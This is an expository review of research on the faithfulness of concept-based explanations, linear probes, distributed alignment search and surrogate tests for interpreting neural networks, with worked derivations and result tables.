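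Layer normalisation, which is common in language models, has no such effect because it calculates the mean and standard deviation across the neurons separately for each input and stores no averages. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also stores nothing, but leaving it on adds noise to the activations.

### How the probe dataset changes the explanation

When the model is properly frozen, only the direction the probe learns changes. It changes partly because the training examples rarely determine a single direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues studied a network layer with far more neurons than they had training examples, and an ordinary probe could separate those examples perfectly for every concept. When one perfect separation exists, there are normally infinitely many, and training produces one of them. They found that two standard training routines, stochastic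 gradient descent and Adam, gave significantly different directions.

Different data can move the direction much further. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained a single ResNet-18, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, with two sets of labelled photographs, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Both belong to Broden, a larger collection that many researchers use for probing. For each of 32 concepts that occur often enough in the two sets, they fitted one CAV on each set and compared the two CAVs.

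The mean cosine similarity was only about 0.08 (the paper gives 0.078 in its text and 0.087 in a figure). The two CAVs for "rock" were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of −0.024, and even "ceiling" reached only 0.267. Yet the probes did well on their own data, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, so someone who checked only these scores would have accepted both directions as the model's representation of "rock".

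Some of this difference would probably appear between two samples of the same dataset, since the direction is so loosely determined. But the explanations also differed in ways that are harder to attribute to chance. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a simple regression to predict the network's answers from the concepts that people had marked in each image. With ADE20k, the top concepts for the scene "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. They also labelled 123 neurons with NetDissect, a method that names each neuron after the concept that activates it most reliably, and 60 of the neurons got very different names from the two datasets. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. These neurons usually scored below the labelling threshold for the other dataset's concept, so most of them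 don't seem to respond strongly to both.

The researchers suspect that the make-up of the datasets is the cause. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images, and "dog" appears in the Pascal explanation of cornfields. They recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. Altering the concept examples, by accident or on purpose, can make a method such as TCAV produce misleading explanations while the model stays the same.

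The available labels also limit what an explanation can mention. Kumar (2026), in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations*, notes that a fixed vocabulary of concepts may bias the explanation and miss important parts of the model's computation. The concepts that do have labels may also be poor choices for an explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the concepts in Broden were much harder to learn than the scenes they were used to explain, with median scores of 7.6% and 37.5% respectively on a measure of precision adjusted for how common each item is. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". If the network is worse at recognising bathtubs than bathrooms, it is hard to see how it could recognise bathrooms by first recognising bathtubs.

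The comparison somewhat favors the scenes, because the network was fully trained on them, while each concept had only a linear classifier on features learned for another purpose. A network might also use partial evidence of a bathtub without being able to identify one reliably. Still, a gap this large is a reason to check how well each concept can be learned before using it in an explanation.

### An upper limit on the error

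Schmalwasser and colleagues tried to measure how much a mismatch between datasets matters for post-hoc concept bottleneck models. In their sense, a concept layer π is faithful if its weights minimise

J = average of L(π(f(x)), c\*(x)) over the images of the task

where c\*(x) stands for the true concept labels and L is a loss that grows as the layer's scores depart from them. The scores of a faithful layer need not be perfect, only the best that a layer of this form can achieve.

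A researcher usually can't compute J, because the task's images have no concept labels. What the researcher has is the probe's error on the auxiliary data, that is, the labelled concept examples from elsewhere. Schmalwasser and colleagues connect the two with a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010:

task error ≤ auxiliary error + d/2 + λ

Here d measures how far apart the two datasets are, and λ is the smallest combined error any single probe could achieve on both. Estimating d from a limited number of images adds another term.

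To estimate d, one trains a second classifier, the discriminator, to tell from the activations alone which dataset an image came from. If its error rate on new images is ε, then

d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

A discriminator that can only guess has ε = 0.5, which gives d = 0. If it is wrong on 45% of images and the probe is wrong on 2% of its auxiliary examples, d is 0.2 and, ignoring λ, the probe should be wrong on at most 12% of the task's images. If the discriminator is wrong on only 10%, d is 1.6 and the limit rises to 82%, which is useless because guessing is wrong only half the time. So the bound is useful only when the datasets are hard to tell apart.

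Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible, assuming that a concept means the same thing in both datasets and only the kind of image differs. That seems reasonable for "red", but a negligible λ also requires a single linear probe that works on both kinds of image. A texture that fills the picture and the same texture on one small square may need different probes.

The estimate seems to work better as a warning sign than as a limit. On Elements, a set of artificial images, d was compared with the change in the probe's error between datasets for every pairing of four datasets, and the correlation was above 0.9. The same comparison using CUB, a set of bird photographs, and Broden, with "bill" in one matched to "beak" in the other, gave a correlation above 0.85. The bird result is weaker evidence because two datasets allow only four pairings, two of which compare a dataset with itself.

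The bird experiment also took its positive examples from one dataset and its negative examples from the other. This copied real practice, where researchers often have no labelled positives for their task. A probe trained this way could separate the examples by learning to tell the datasets apart, without learning the concept.

The estimate is useful mainly because it needs no concept labels for the task. Anyone with a frozen model and two sets of images can calculate it before trusting a probe.

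### The Elements experiment

The Elements dataset allows a direct test because the concepts in every image are known. The images contain simple objects with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a small network on images with several objects and then froze it. The bottleneck model's task was to classify images with a single object into 36 classes.

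They trained the concept layer on four kinds of example, keeping the meaning of each concept the same. One kind came from the task itself. Two were images of several objects, where every object had the concept in one kind and at least one object had it in the other. The fourth was abstract patterns that shared the concept but looked nothing like the task examples.

For each set, they measured the cosine between the learned directions and reference directions from probes fitted to the full task data with correct labels. They also fed the concept scores to two classifiers. One was the usual trained classifier h, and the other applied the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, under which "red", "striped" and "square" make a red striped square.

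| Source of concept examples | Cosine with reference direction | Concept accuracy on own data | Concept accuracy on task | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task itself | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with it | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Abstract patterns | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

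The probes trained on abstract patterns learned directions far from the reference, and the correct rule, applied to their concept scores, got only 21% of the images right. The two figures that researchers usually report don't reveal this problem, because the probes were right on 98% of their own examples and the finished bottleneck model classified every image correctly. The trained classifier had learned to predict the classes from concept scores that no longer matched their names, so a user who read its weights as statements about "striped" and "red" would have been misled.

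A concept accuracy of 0.77 is also worse than it sounds. If the 36 classes combine, for example, four shapes, three colours and three textures, then each object has three of the ten concepts, and a probe that always predicted "absent" would be right 70% of the time.

That figure may also explain the odd second row, where the directions were as good as they could be but concept accuracy was exactly 0.70. One object probably activates a concept more weakly than several do, so the scores may rarely have crossed a threshold learned from crowded images. The correct rule still reached 0.99, which makes sense if it picks the highest-scoring shape, colour and texture and ignores the thresholds. If so, a new threshold would repair these probes but not the ones trained on abstract patterns, because their directions are wrong.

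### Random concept layers

Even random concept layers can reach competitive accuracy, which makes the trained classifier's perfect score in every row less surprising. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested such layers by scaling each random "concept" to length 1, freezing the layer, and training only h.

On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose towards that of a classifier without a bottleneck as the number of random concepts grew. Layers of the same size built from real concept collections did only marginally better. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, the bird photographs and Elements.

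They also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the original activations from the random scores, and its error fell steadily as the number of concepts grew. In theory, the number of random concepts needed to rebuild the activations grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in which they really vary, and only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so even a large network may not need many.

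A bottleneck model's accuracy therefore means little unless it is compared with that of a random layer of the same size. In these experiments, the difference was very small.

### Labels from another model

Training the probe on the task's own images, with labels from another model, avoids a mismatch between datasets. Some methods use CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, and others use Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a written description. The drawback is that some of the labels will be wrong.

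The update rule for the probe shows when wrong labels matter. Write c̃ for the machine's label and c\* for the true one. Training settles when the corrections cancel out, that is, when (p − c̃)a averages zero for every neuron. If we now check the finished probe against the true labels, the average correction is

average of (p − c\*)a = average of (p − c̃)a + average of (c̃ − c\*)a

The first term on the right is zero, so only the second remains. The probe is therefore also the best one for the true labels if the product of the label error, c̃ − c\*, and each neuron's activation averages to zero. Schmalwasser and colleagues call this condition error orthogonality. A labelling model that outputs "boat" whenever it detects water violates it badly, because its errors correlate with the activations of the neurons for water, and the probe learns "water" as part of "boat".

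They expect random errors to be harmless, and in practice the errors were nearly harmless, but the formula doesn't quite explain why. Suppose there are 100 striped and 100 plain images, a neuron that is 1 for stripes and 0 otherwise, and a labeller that flips a random quarter of the labels in each group. The 25 errors on striped images are all −1, because a label of 1 can only change to 0, so the errors multiplied by the activations add up to −25 rather than zero. The best probe for these labels gives striped images a probability of 0.75 and plain ones 0.25. It is less confident than it should be, but with the threshold at 0.5 it still classifies all 200 images correctly, because every image has the same chance of a wrong label and that chance is below one half.

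The results on Elements show how misleading a probe's score on machine-made labels can be:

| Source of labels | Accuracy against those labels | Accuracy against true labels | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.04 |

The probes trained with random errors agreed with only 75% of their labels, mostly because a quarter of those labels were wrong. CLIP's probes agreed with more of their labels but were right far less often. As before, the trained classifier's accuracy was at least 0.99 in every case, so it did not reveal these problems.

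Grounding DINO had the best concept accuracy of the three labelling models, but its correct-rule score was barely above the 0.028 expected from guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that it labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but had trouble detecting the other concepts when they were present. Since most concepts are absent from any one image, a probe that misses the ones present can still have a high average accuracy, even though it can't distinguish one object from another. The researchers attribute the trouble to the test images, which are geometric shapes on a white background, whereas Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs. The labels may well be better on real photographs, although on the bird images, too, the errors of all three models were significantly correlated with the network's activations.

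Two of the study's measures work poorly in this part of the experiment. One is the cosine between a probe and the reference direction, which was between 0.02 and 0.05 in all four rows, including the one whose probes were right 98% of the time. A low cosine alone doesn't prove that a probe is wrong, because these probes were trained with a different procedure than the reference directions, and many directions can separate the same images.

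The other measure is the average correlation between label errors and activations, which the authors propose as a way to rank labelling models. It was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Grounding DINO is therefore the best choice by this criterion, yet its probes did worst under the correct rule. The three correlations differ very little, and the criterion ignores the number of errors, which the authors say must also be considered. Calculating the correlation also requires true labels for at least a sample of images.

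### Three tests for stray cues

A probe can learn a stray cue, such as pasture for "horse", even from perfectly labeled task images, and a discriminator would find no mismatch. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures of concept alignment to detect such cues. They tested these measures on the same frozen ResNet-50 they used in their other experiments.

Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after the researchers replace the background of each test image with a random picture that doesn't contain the concept. A probe that has learned what a horse looks like should still recognise one on a beach. Ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the drop may come from the editing, because a horse pasted onto an unrelated scene is unlike anything the network trained on. But the probes that learned from outlines of the object, described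 below, lost much less accuracy on the same edited images, so the editing is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

The segmentation score measures where in the image the probe finds its evidence. A linear probe's score is a sum of contributions, one for each neuron, and in an image network each neuron belongs to a particular place in the picture. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the object's outline. If the horse contributes 3 and the grass contributes 1, the score is 0.75. Ordinary probes averaged 0.16, so most of their evidence came from outside the object. (A probe that spread its evidence evenly would score whatever share of the picture the object fills, so a low figure is less damning for small objects.)

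The maps behind this score also showed that probes for "building" often relied on an unexpected cue, the upper corners of the image. The researchers suspect that the corners serve as a rough test for sky, and thus for whether the scene is outdoors.

Augmentation robustness tests whether the probe's score stays put under edits that leave the concept in place, such as mirroring the image, removing its colour, adding noise or changing the background. If Δ is the resulting change in the activations and v is the CAV with length 1, then

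R = 1 − average of |v · Δ| / ‖Δ‖

A value of 1 means the edits never move the activations along the CAV, and 0 means they move the activations only along the CAV. Ordinary probes scored 0.99 for mirroring and 0.94 for new backgrounds.

In a space with many dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles, so these values are less reassuring than they seem. In a layer with 10,000 neurons, a CAV chosen at random would score about 0.992. A score of 0.94 therefore means that changing the background moves the activations along the concept's direction much more than chance would. Because a probe that detects nothing can get an excellent score, the measure is more useful for comparing probes than for judging one on its own.

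One of the training changes that helped was giving the probe the same weight for a feature wherever it appears in the picture, which makes it harder for the probe to learn that the upper left corner matters. With this restriction, ordinary accuracy rose from 83% to 85%, hard accuracy from 55% to 57%, and the segmentation score from 0.16 to 0.19.

Another approach was to train the probe on outlines of the object instead of a single label for each image. These probes did best on new backgrounds. With the position restriction added, they reached 61% hard accuracy and a segmentation score of 0.23. But their ordinary accuracy was only 73%, so a researcher who selected probes by that measure would have rejected them. Somebody also has to draw the outlines, and the probes tend to pick up textures, such as shiny metal for "car", more than the parts that distinguish one object from another.

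More examples also improved the ordinary probes, but not the pattern CAVs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compute a pattern CAV by subtracting the average activations without the concept from the average with it. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one on a beach hardly changes the average, but a trained classifier can shift its boundary to classify that horse correctly.

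## Testing an explanation against the unchanged model

A probe can detect the right concept in an unaltered model and still give a wrong idea of how the model works, because the model may carry information through its layers without using it to produce an answer.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers trained to count objects. These models cut an image into patches and keep a separate list of activations, called a token, for each patch. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the tokens that covered the objects, but replacing these tokens with ones from another image did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the object tokens did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. Relying on probes can therefore lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate a layer's role.

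*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that finding out whether a model uses the direction a probe has found requires changing the activations along that direction and seeing how the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, doesn't count probing alone as a mechanistic explanation.

### Why an unregularised probe favours quiet directions

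In the birth-year experiment from a 2026 workshop paper by Emneby and colleagues, the least-squares probe predicted well, but swapping activations along its direction had no useful effect. The reason follows from the formula for the probe's weights, which can be derived in a few steps.

Subtract the average from the activations and from the target, so that both are centred on zero, and describe each list of activations by its coordinates along the principal directions. These coordinates are uncorrelated over the dataset, so the best weight for one direction doesn't depend on the weights for the others. Let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j along one direction, fⱼ the target and w the weight. Ridge regression minimises

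Σ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

At the minimum the derivative with respect to w is zero, so wΣzⱼ² − Σzⱼfⱼ + λw = 0. Dividing by the number of examples n and solving for w gives

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the average of zⱼfⱼ and σ² the average of zⱼ². Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0.

A direction unrelated to the target still has some chance covariance with it, typically about σs/√n in size, where s is the target's standard deviation. Least squares divides this covariance by σ², which gives a weight of about s/(σ√n). This weight grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

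Suppose there are 10,000 examples, the target has a standard deviation of 1, and the layer has two principal directions. The model uses only one of them.

| | Direction the model uses | Direction the model ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 3 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 9 | 0.0001 |
| Covariance with target | 0.9 | 0.0001 (chance) |
| Least-squares weight | 0.1 | 1 |
| Ridge weight, λ = 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |

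Least squares puts ten times as much weight on the ignored direction, so the probe points 84° away from the direction the model uses. The probe still predicts almost as well, because the ignored coordinate is so small that even a weight of 1 adds almost nothing to the prediction.

An intervention does reveal the problem. Suppose the coordinate that the model uses is −3 for one person and 3 for another, and we replace the first person's value along the probe's direction with the second person's. The used coordinate should move by 6 but moves by only about 0.06. The ignored coordinate moves by about 0.6, which is about 60 times its standard deviation and takes the activations well outside their natural distribution. With the ridge probe, the same swap moves the used coordinate by almost the full 6.

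The derivation shows how least squares can fail, but it doesn't guarantee that ridge regression works. A direction with a large variance and a real correlation with the target gets a large ridge weight even if the model doesn't use it. The penalty also doesn't simply favour large variance. In Llama-2-7B, the ridge probe gave little weight to the largest principal component, which had about 6,700 times the variance of the chosen ridge direction.

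### Distributed alignment search

Emneby and colleagues judged the two probes by comparing them with a direction chosen only for its effect on the model's output. They found this direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023).

Geiger and colleagues explain the idea with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Each input is 0 or 1. The network calculates two activations,

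h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q  and  h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. Someone might guess that h₁ stands for p. To test this, we run the network on p = 0 and q = 1, but replace h₁ with its value for p = 1 and q = 1, which is 0.60. If the guess is right, the network should now answer "true". But h₂ is still 0.94, the sum is 1.54, and the answer is "false".

The guess fails because the network rotates its inputs by 20°, so each activation mixes p and q. Rotating the activations back by 20° gives two coordinates that equal p and q exactly. If we swap the first coordinate and then reapply the network's rotation, the activations become 0.60 and 1.28, their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

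DAS searches for such a rotation. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about the steps of the computation, such as "the network computes p and q separately and then combines them". For many pairs of inputs, DAS rotates the activations, swaps the chosen coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to what the hypothesis predicts for the same swap. The network stays frozen. The share of swaps that produce the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

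For birth years, Emneby and colleagues limited the search to a single direction in layer 8. They summarised the model's answer as the average of the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the model gives each digit as the decade. The intervention loss is the mean squared error between this average and the birth decade of the person who supplied the swapped-in value.

| Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along it | Angle to DAS |
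|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The model also has a loss of 13.7 with no intervention. DAS unsurprisingly did best, because it was trained on this loss. The ridge probe's angle is more informative. The probe was trained only to predict birth years, yet its direction is 26° from the DAS direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions would be nearly at right angles.

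Still, the intervention outcomes influenced the ridge result, because Emneby and colleagues used them to choose both the penalty and layer 8. They had only about a dozen penalties to choose from, so selection alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 13.7 to 7.1. But a researcher who chose the penalty by prediction error alone could easily have found a less effective direction.

Even the best direction gives only partial control, since a loss of 6.4 corresponds to a typical error of about two and a half decades. If the births were spread evenly over the century, a model that always predicted the midpoint, 4.5, would have a loss of 8.25, so the average loss is weak evidence of how well the swaps work. Plots of 400 individual swaps are better evidence, and they show that with the ridge direction, the predicted decade tended to move further when the two people's decades were further apart. With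 the least-squares direction, it barely moved.

### Is this just overfitting?

The objection that the least-squares probe had simply overfitted, and that any careful researcher would have noticed, is largely right for Llama-2-7B. When Emneby and colleagues held back a fifth of the prompts, the least-squares error was 0.05 on the training prompts and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge error was 0.27 and 0.28.

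Their other experiment is harder to dismiss. It used a small transformer that other researchers had trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. Predicting the next symbol well requires estimating how likely each hidden state is, given the symbols so far, and one can calculate the ideal estimate exactly. On held-out sequences, the least-squares probe recovered these ideal estimates with about a tenth of the ridge probe's error (0.00043 against 0.0049), but steering the network along the least-squares probe's directions had almost no effect.

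In the main version of this experiment, Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes to every sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling noise could not explain the results. The intervention loss was 0.214 for least squares, 0.00195 for ridge and 0.00188 for DAS. A single direction with almost no variance accounted for 92% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. They do not explain why such low-variance directions covary with the target at all when the data are complete.

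Several directions that have no effect separately might still have one together. A check for this on Llama-2-7B used DAS to search every combination of the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights and found no effective direction. These components hold only about 35% of the probe's squared weight, so the check is useful but incomplete.

Llama-2-7B dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models. The algebra doesn't depend on the model's age, but the amount of weight on quiet directions might differ in newer models. The theory also covers only probes that predict a number, whereas most concept probes are classifiers.

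### Reading a probe's weights feature by feature

A probe's direction can influence the output even when the largest parts of its weight have little effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true statements in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. The model had instructions to answer deceptively whether statements were true or false. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would give fewer than one.

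They then removed features during the run and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Some difference was predictable, because the researchers had picked the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. The gap was narrower when they ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, with shared features changing 12% of the answers and probe-only features 8.5%.

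The 16 features chosen by both activity and alignment with the probe changed 17.6% of the answers, while the 16 chosen by alignment alone changed 6.1%. This fits the algebra of the regression probes, where a large weight means little if the activations hardly vary in that direction. A list of a probe's largest weights may therefore include features that the model scarcely uses.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

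Interventions test whether a direction affects the model's behavior, but they don't establish that the researcher has named it correctly. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". DAS found a group of coordinates that behaved in every swap as if they encoded the relation "the first word implies the second". A further search split the group almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The network had stored the two words rather than the relation between them, so a researcher who stopped after the first search would have named the wrong concept.

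Geiger and colleagues trained another network to compare pairs of objects for equality. In it, they found coordinates for "these two are the same" that they couldn't split in this way, which is better evidence that the network represents the relation itself.

DAS can also raise intervention accuracy in a network that hasn't been trained. Geiger and colleagues ran it on networks with random weights, whose answers were no better than guessing. It couldn't raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could when a layer had vastly more neurons than the 16 input numbers, because a wide enough layer contains random structure that DAS can exploit.

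In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replace the rotation in DAS with an arbitrary invertible map and prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network then matches any algorithm. Their maps reached 100% intervention accuracy on untrained language models on the task of identifying which person in a sentence receives something. Restricting the method to linear maps avoids this result, but only by assuming that the model encodes its information linearly. A high DAS score therefore supports a hypothesis only under that assumption, and running the same search on an untrained network is a sensible control.

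*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, found DAS consistently best at locating the variables of a known algorithm. It also notes that DAS is the only method in the comparison that learns from the algorithm's outputs. So DAS is a good standard for testing existing hypotheses, but it doesn't generate new ones.

### How a flexible surrogate can hide a poor explanation

Many explanations make a larger claim than a single probe does. They present a list of concepts, each with an importance, as the reason for a prediction. One can test such a list by calculating an output from it, using a function called a surrogate, and comparing the result with the model's real output.

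The choice of surrogate affects what a good match shows. A simple surrogate adds up the concept scores, weighted by importance, as a reader of the explanation might. A flexible one can learn its own mapping from the scores to the output, so a good match may reflect that mapping rather than what a reader can learn from the explanation. Bottleneck models carry the same risk, since trained classifiers reach competitive accuracy even on random concept layers.

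Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found this weakness in earlier tests. The surrogate for ConceptSHAP, a method for discovering concepts, has about a million trainable weights. It rebuilds the layer's activations from the concept scores and passes them to the model's own final layer. The surrogate for another method, ICE, also rebuilds the activations but has no trainable weights. Neither surrogate uses the concept importances that the explanation shows to readers.

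Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, SURF, starts from the model's final layer. Leaving out a constant, the score for class i is h · fᵢ, where h is the list of activations and fᵢ the layer's weights for that class. This equals the projection of h onto the direction of fᵢ, multiplied by the length of fᵢ. For example, if h is (2, 1) and fᵢ is (3, 4), the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 2 and the length is 5, so the score is 10. The direction plays the part of a concept and the length plays the part of its importance. SURF applies the same rule to any explanation:

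ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖpᵢₖ

Here pᵢₖ is the score of concept k in the explanation for class i and αᵢₖ is its importance. There is nothing to train.

SURF compares the result with the model's output over all classes in two ways. The first is the average absolute difference between the raw scores. The second, SURF-EMD, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, and it ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1. If the model gives "zebra" 0.9 and "horse" 0.1, and the surrogate gives them 0.6 and 0.4, SURF-EMD is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3.

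### The check with random concepts

Nobody has a set of explanations whose faithfulness is known, so Kumar and Ahuja made three that can be clearly ranked by faithfulness. The perfect explanation consists of the final layer's own weights, written as one direction and one importance per class. The second keeps the directions but draws the importances at random, and the worst draws both at random. A sound test should score the three in that order.

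They ran the check on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned to recognise 101 kinds of object. The table gives the share of images on which the surrogate and the model had the same top class, followed by SURF-EMD.

| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 9%; 0.865 | 9%; 0.865 | 98%; 0.125 |
| ICE | 100%; 0 | 100%; 0 | 3%; 0.882 |
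| SURF | 100%; 0 | 97.5%; 0.862 | 1%; 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's surrogate rated random concepts far above the perfect explanation. ICE's surrogate couldn't detect random importances because it doesn't use importances. Only SURF ranked the perfect explanation, random concepts and random importances in the right order.

The ConceptSHAP figures are odd even for a flexible surrogate, which should also be able to learn from the perfect explanation. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the surrogate with a different loss, it matched the model's top class on only about 6% of images in all three cases. Unstable training therefore seems to be part of the problem. That is still a reason not to use the test, because a user can't tell whether a score comes from the explanation or from the surrogate's training.

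The middle column also shows that a surrogate can agree with the model on the top class without matching its probabilities. With random importances, SURF's surrogate picked the model's top class for 97.5% of images, but its probabilities were nearly as far off as those of the fully random explanation.

### Results for seven methods

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods that discover concepts automatically, with five concepts per class. On the same ResNet-50 they found:

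| Method | Same top class | SURF-EMD |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |

Even the best method misplaces about a fifth of the probability. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP do about as badly as the random explanation by this measure, though CRAFT usually gets the top class right. For a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network by 3.67 years on average. That difference is considerable, since the network's own average error was 5.14 years, according to the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*.

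With more concepts, CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure. MCD and HU-MCD, which represent each concept by several directions instead of one, improved steadily and then levelled off.

The comparison may be unfair to some methods. Most of them find the concepts for a class using only images of that class, to explain why the network chose it. SURF also uses the concepts for "zebra" to predict the zebra score of a photograph of a cab, where they may not apply, and Kumar and Ahuja think this accounts for much of the error. That error might not matter to a reader who only wants to know why one image got the label "zebra", but such a reader shouldn't treat the explanation as an account of how the network chooses between classes.

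The ranking holds only in part for the two other networks in the supplement. The autoencoder had the lowest SURF-EMD on both, but on VGG11 its score was 0.567, and its surrogate matched the top class on only 62% of images, compared with 94% for ICE.

SURF works only at the final layer, where the step to the output is linear, so it can't test explanations of earlier layers. It also can't distinguish between two directions that have the same activations on all the test images. Suppose a class score depends only on the first of two neurons, and both have the same activation on every image. An explanation that names the second neuron gets a perfect SURF score, and only an intervention could show that it is wrong.

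An explanation can get a perfect score without being useful. In the random-concept check, the explanation with the perfect score is the final layer's weights, which nobody has translated into words.

### Tests that delete a concept

Another common approach is to delete the most important concepts and see how much the model's performance falls. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, describe a version for a linear concept v, which replaces the activations h with

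h − (v · h / v · v)v

This is the smallest change that brings the concept's score to zero. With h = (2, 1) and v = (0, 1), the result is (2, 0).

Unlike SURF, this test intervenes on the model, so it can in principle distinguish a concept the model uses from one that merely occurs alongside it. Kumar and Ahuja object that a score of zero needn't mean the concept is absent, that deleting one concept may disturb others, and that the altered activations may lie outside the natural distribution. They decline to use deletion tests at all. Their refusal seems too strict for a single concept, since the birth-year swaps are also interventions and gave informative results. But their objections are a good reason to compare every deletion with an equally large change in a random direction.

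The measures can also be unreliable. Li and colleagues calculated each of their measures twice for the same concepts and compared results across subsets of the data. They rejected four for low reliability, including a faithfulness measure based on how the model's training loss changes with a tiny step along the concept.

### Can someone predict the model from the explanation?

A surrogate does the arithmetic exactly, which a human reader won't. Simulatability tests instead measure whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) automated such a test in *ConSim* by using language models as the readers.

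One of their classifiers sorts short biographies by occupation. The simulator, usually GPT-4o-mini, first receives a task description and a list of concepts that matter for each occupation, such as "surgery" for surgeons. In most versions it then receives some biographies with the classifier's answers. Finally, it predicts the classifier's answers for new biographies without explanations of those answers, because an explanation could give the answer away. The score is the share of the classifier's answers, including its mistakes, that the simulator predicts correctly.

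Human studies of this size would be very expensive. Poché and colleagues covered 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, method and prompt for about $7. They compared concept methods by how often one led to a higher score than another in the same setting, counting a tie as half a win. The win rates against no explanation at all were:

| Source of the concepts | Win rate against no explanation |
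|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 65% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 57% |
| Independent component analysis | 57% |
| Single neurons | 53% |
| Principal component analysis | 47% |
| Singular value decomposition | 44% |

The last two methods capture as much of the activations as possible in a few directions. They tend to preserve information well, but their explanations were slightly worse than no explanation, so an explanation can evidently retain most of what is in the activations and still be of little help to its reader. Across all methods, simulatability correlated modestly with four measures of faithfulness, with rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.46.

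Poché and colleagues found a loophole in their own test. When the classes had their real names, explanations made no detectable difference to how well the simulator predicted the classifier. The simulator could presumably recognise a surgeon's biography without help, and since the classifier is usually right, the correct answer was usually the classifier's answer too. Explanations clearly helped only when the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". A stronger simulator might well work out from the examples what the anonymous classes are, so the problem could get worse as language models improve.

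Two simulators from Google, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, ranked the methods similarly on a subset of the settings. This suggests the result isn't specific to one model, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge there is no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

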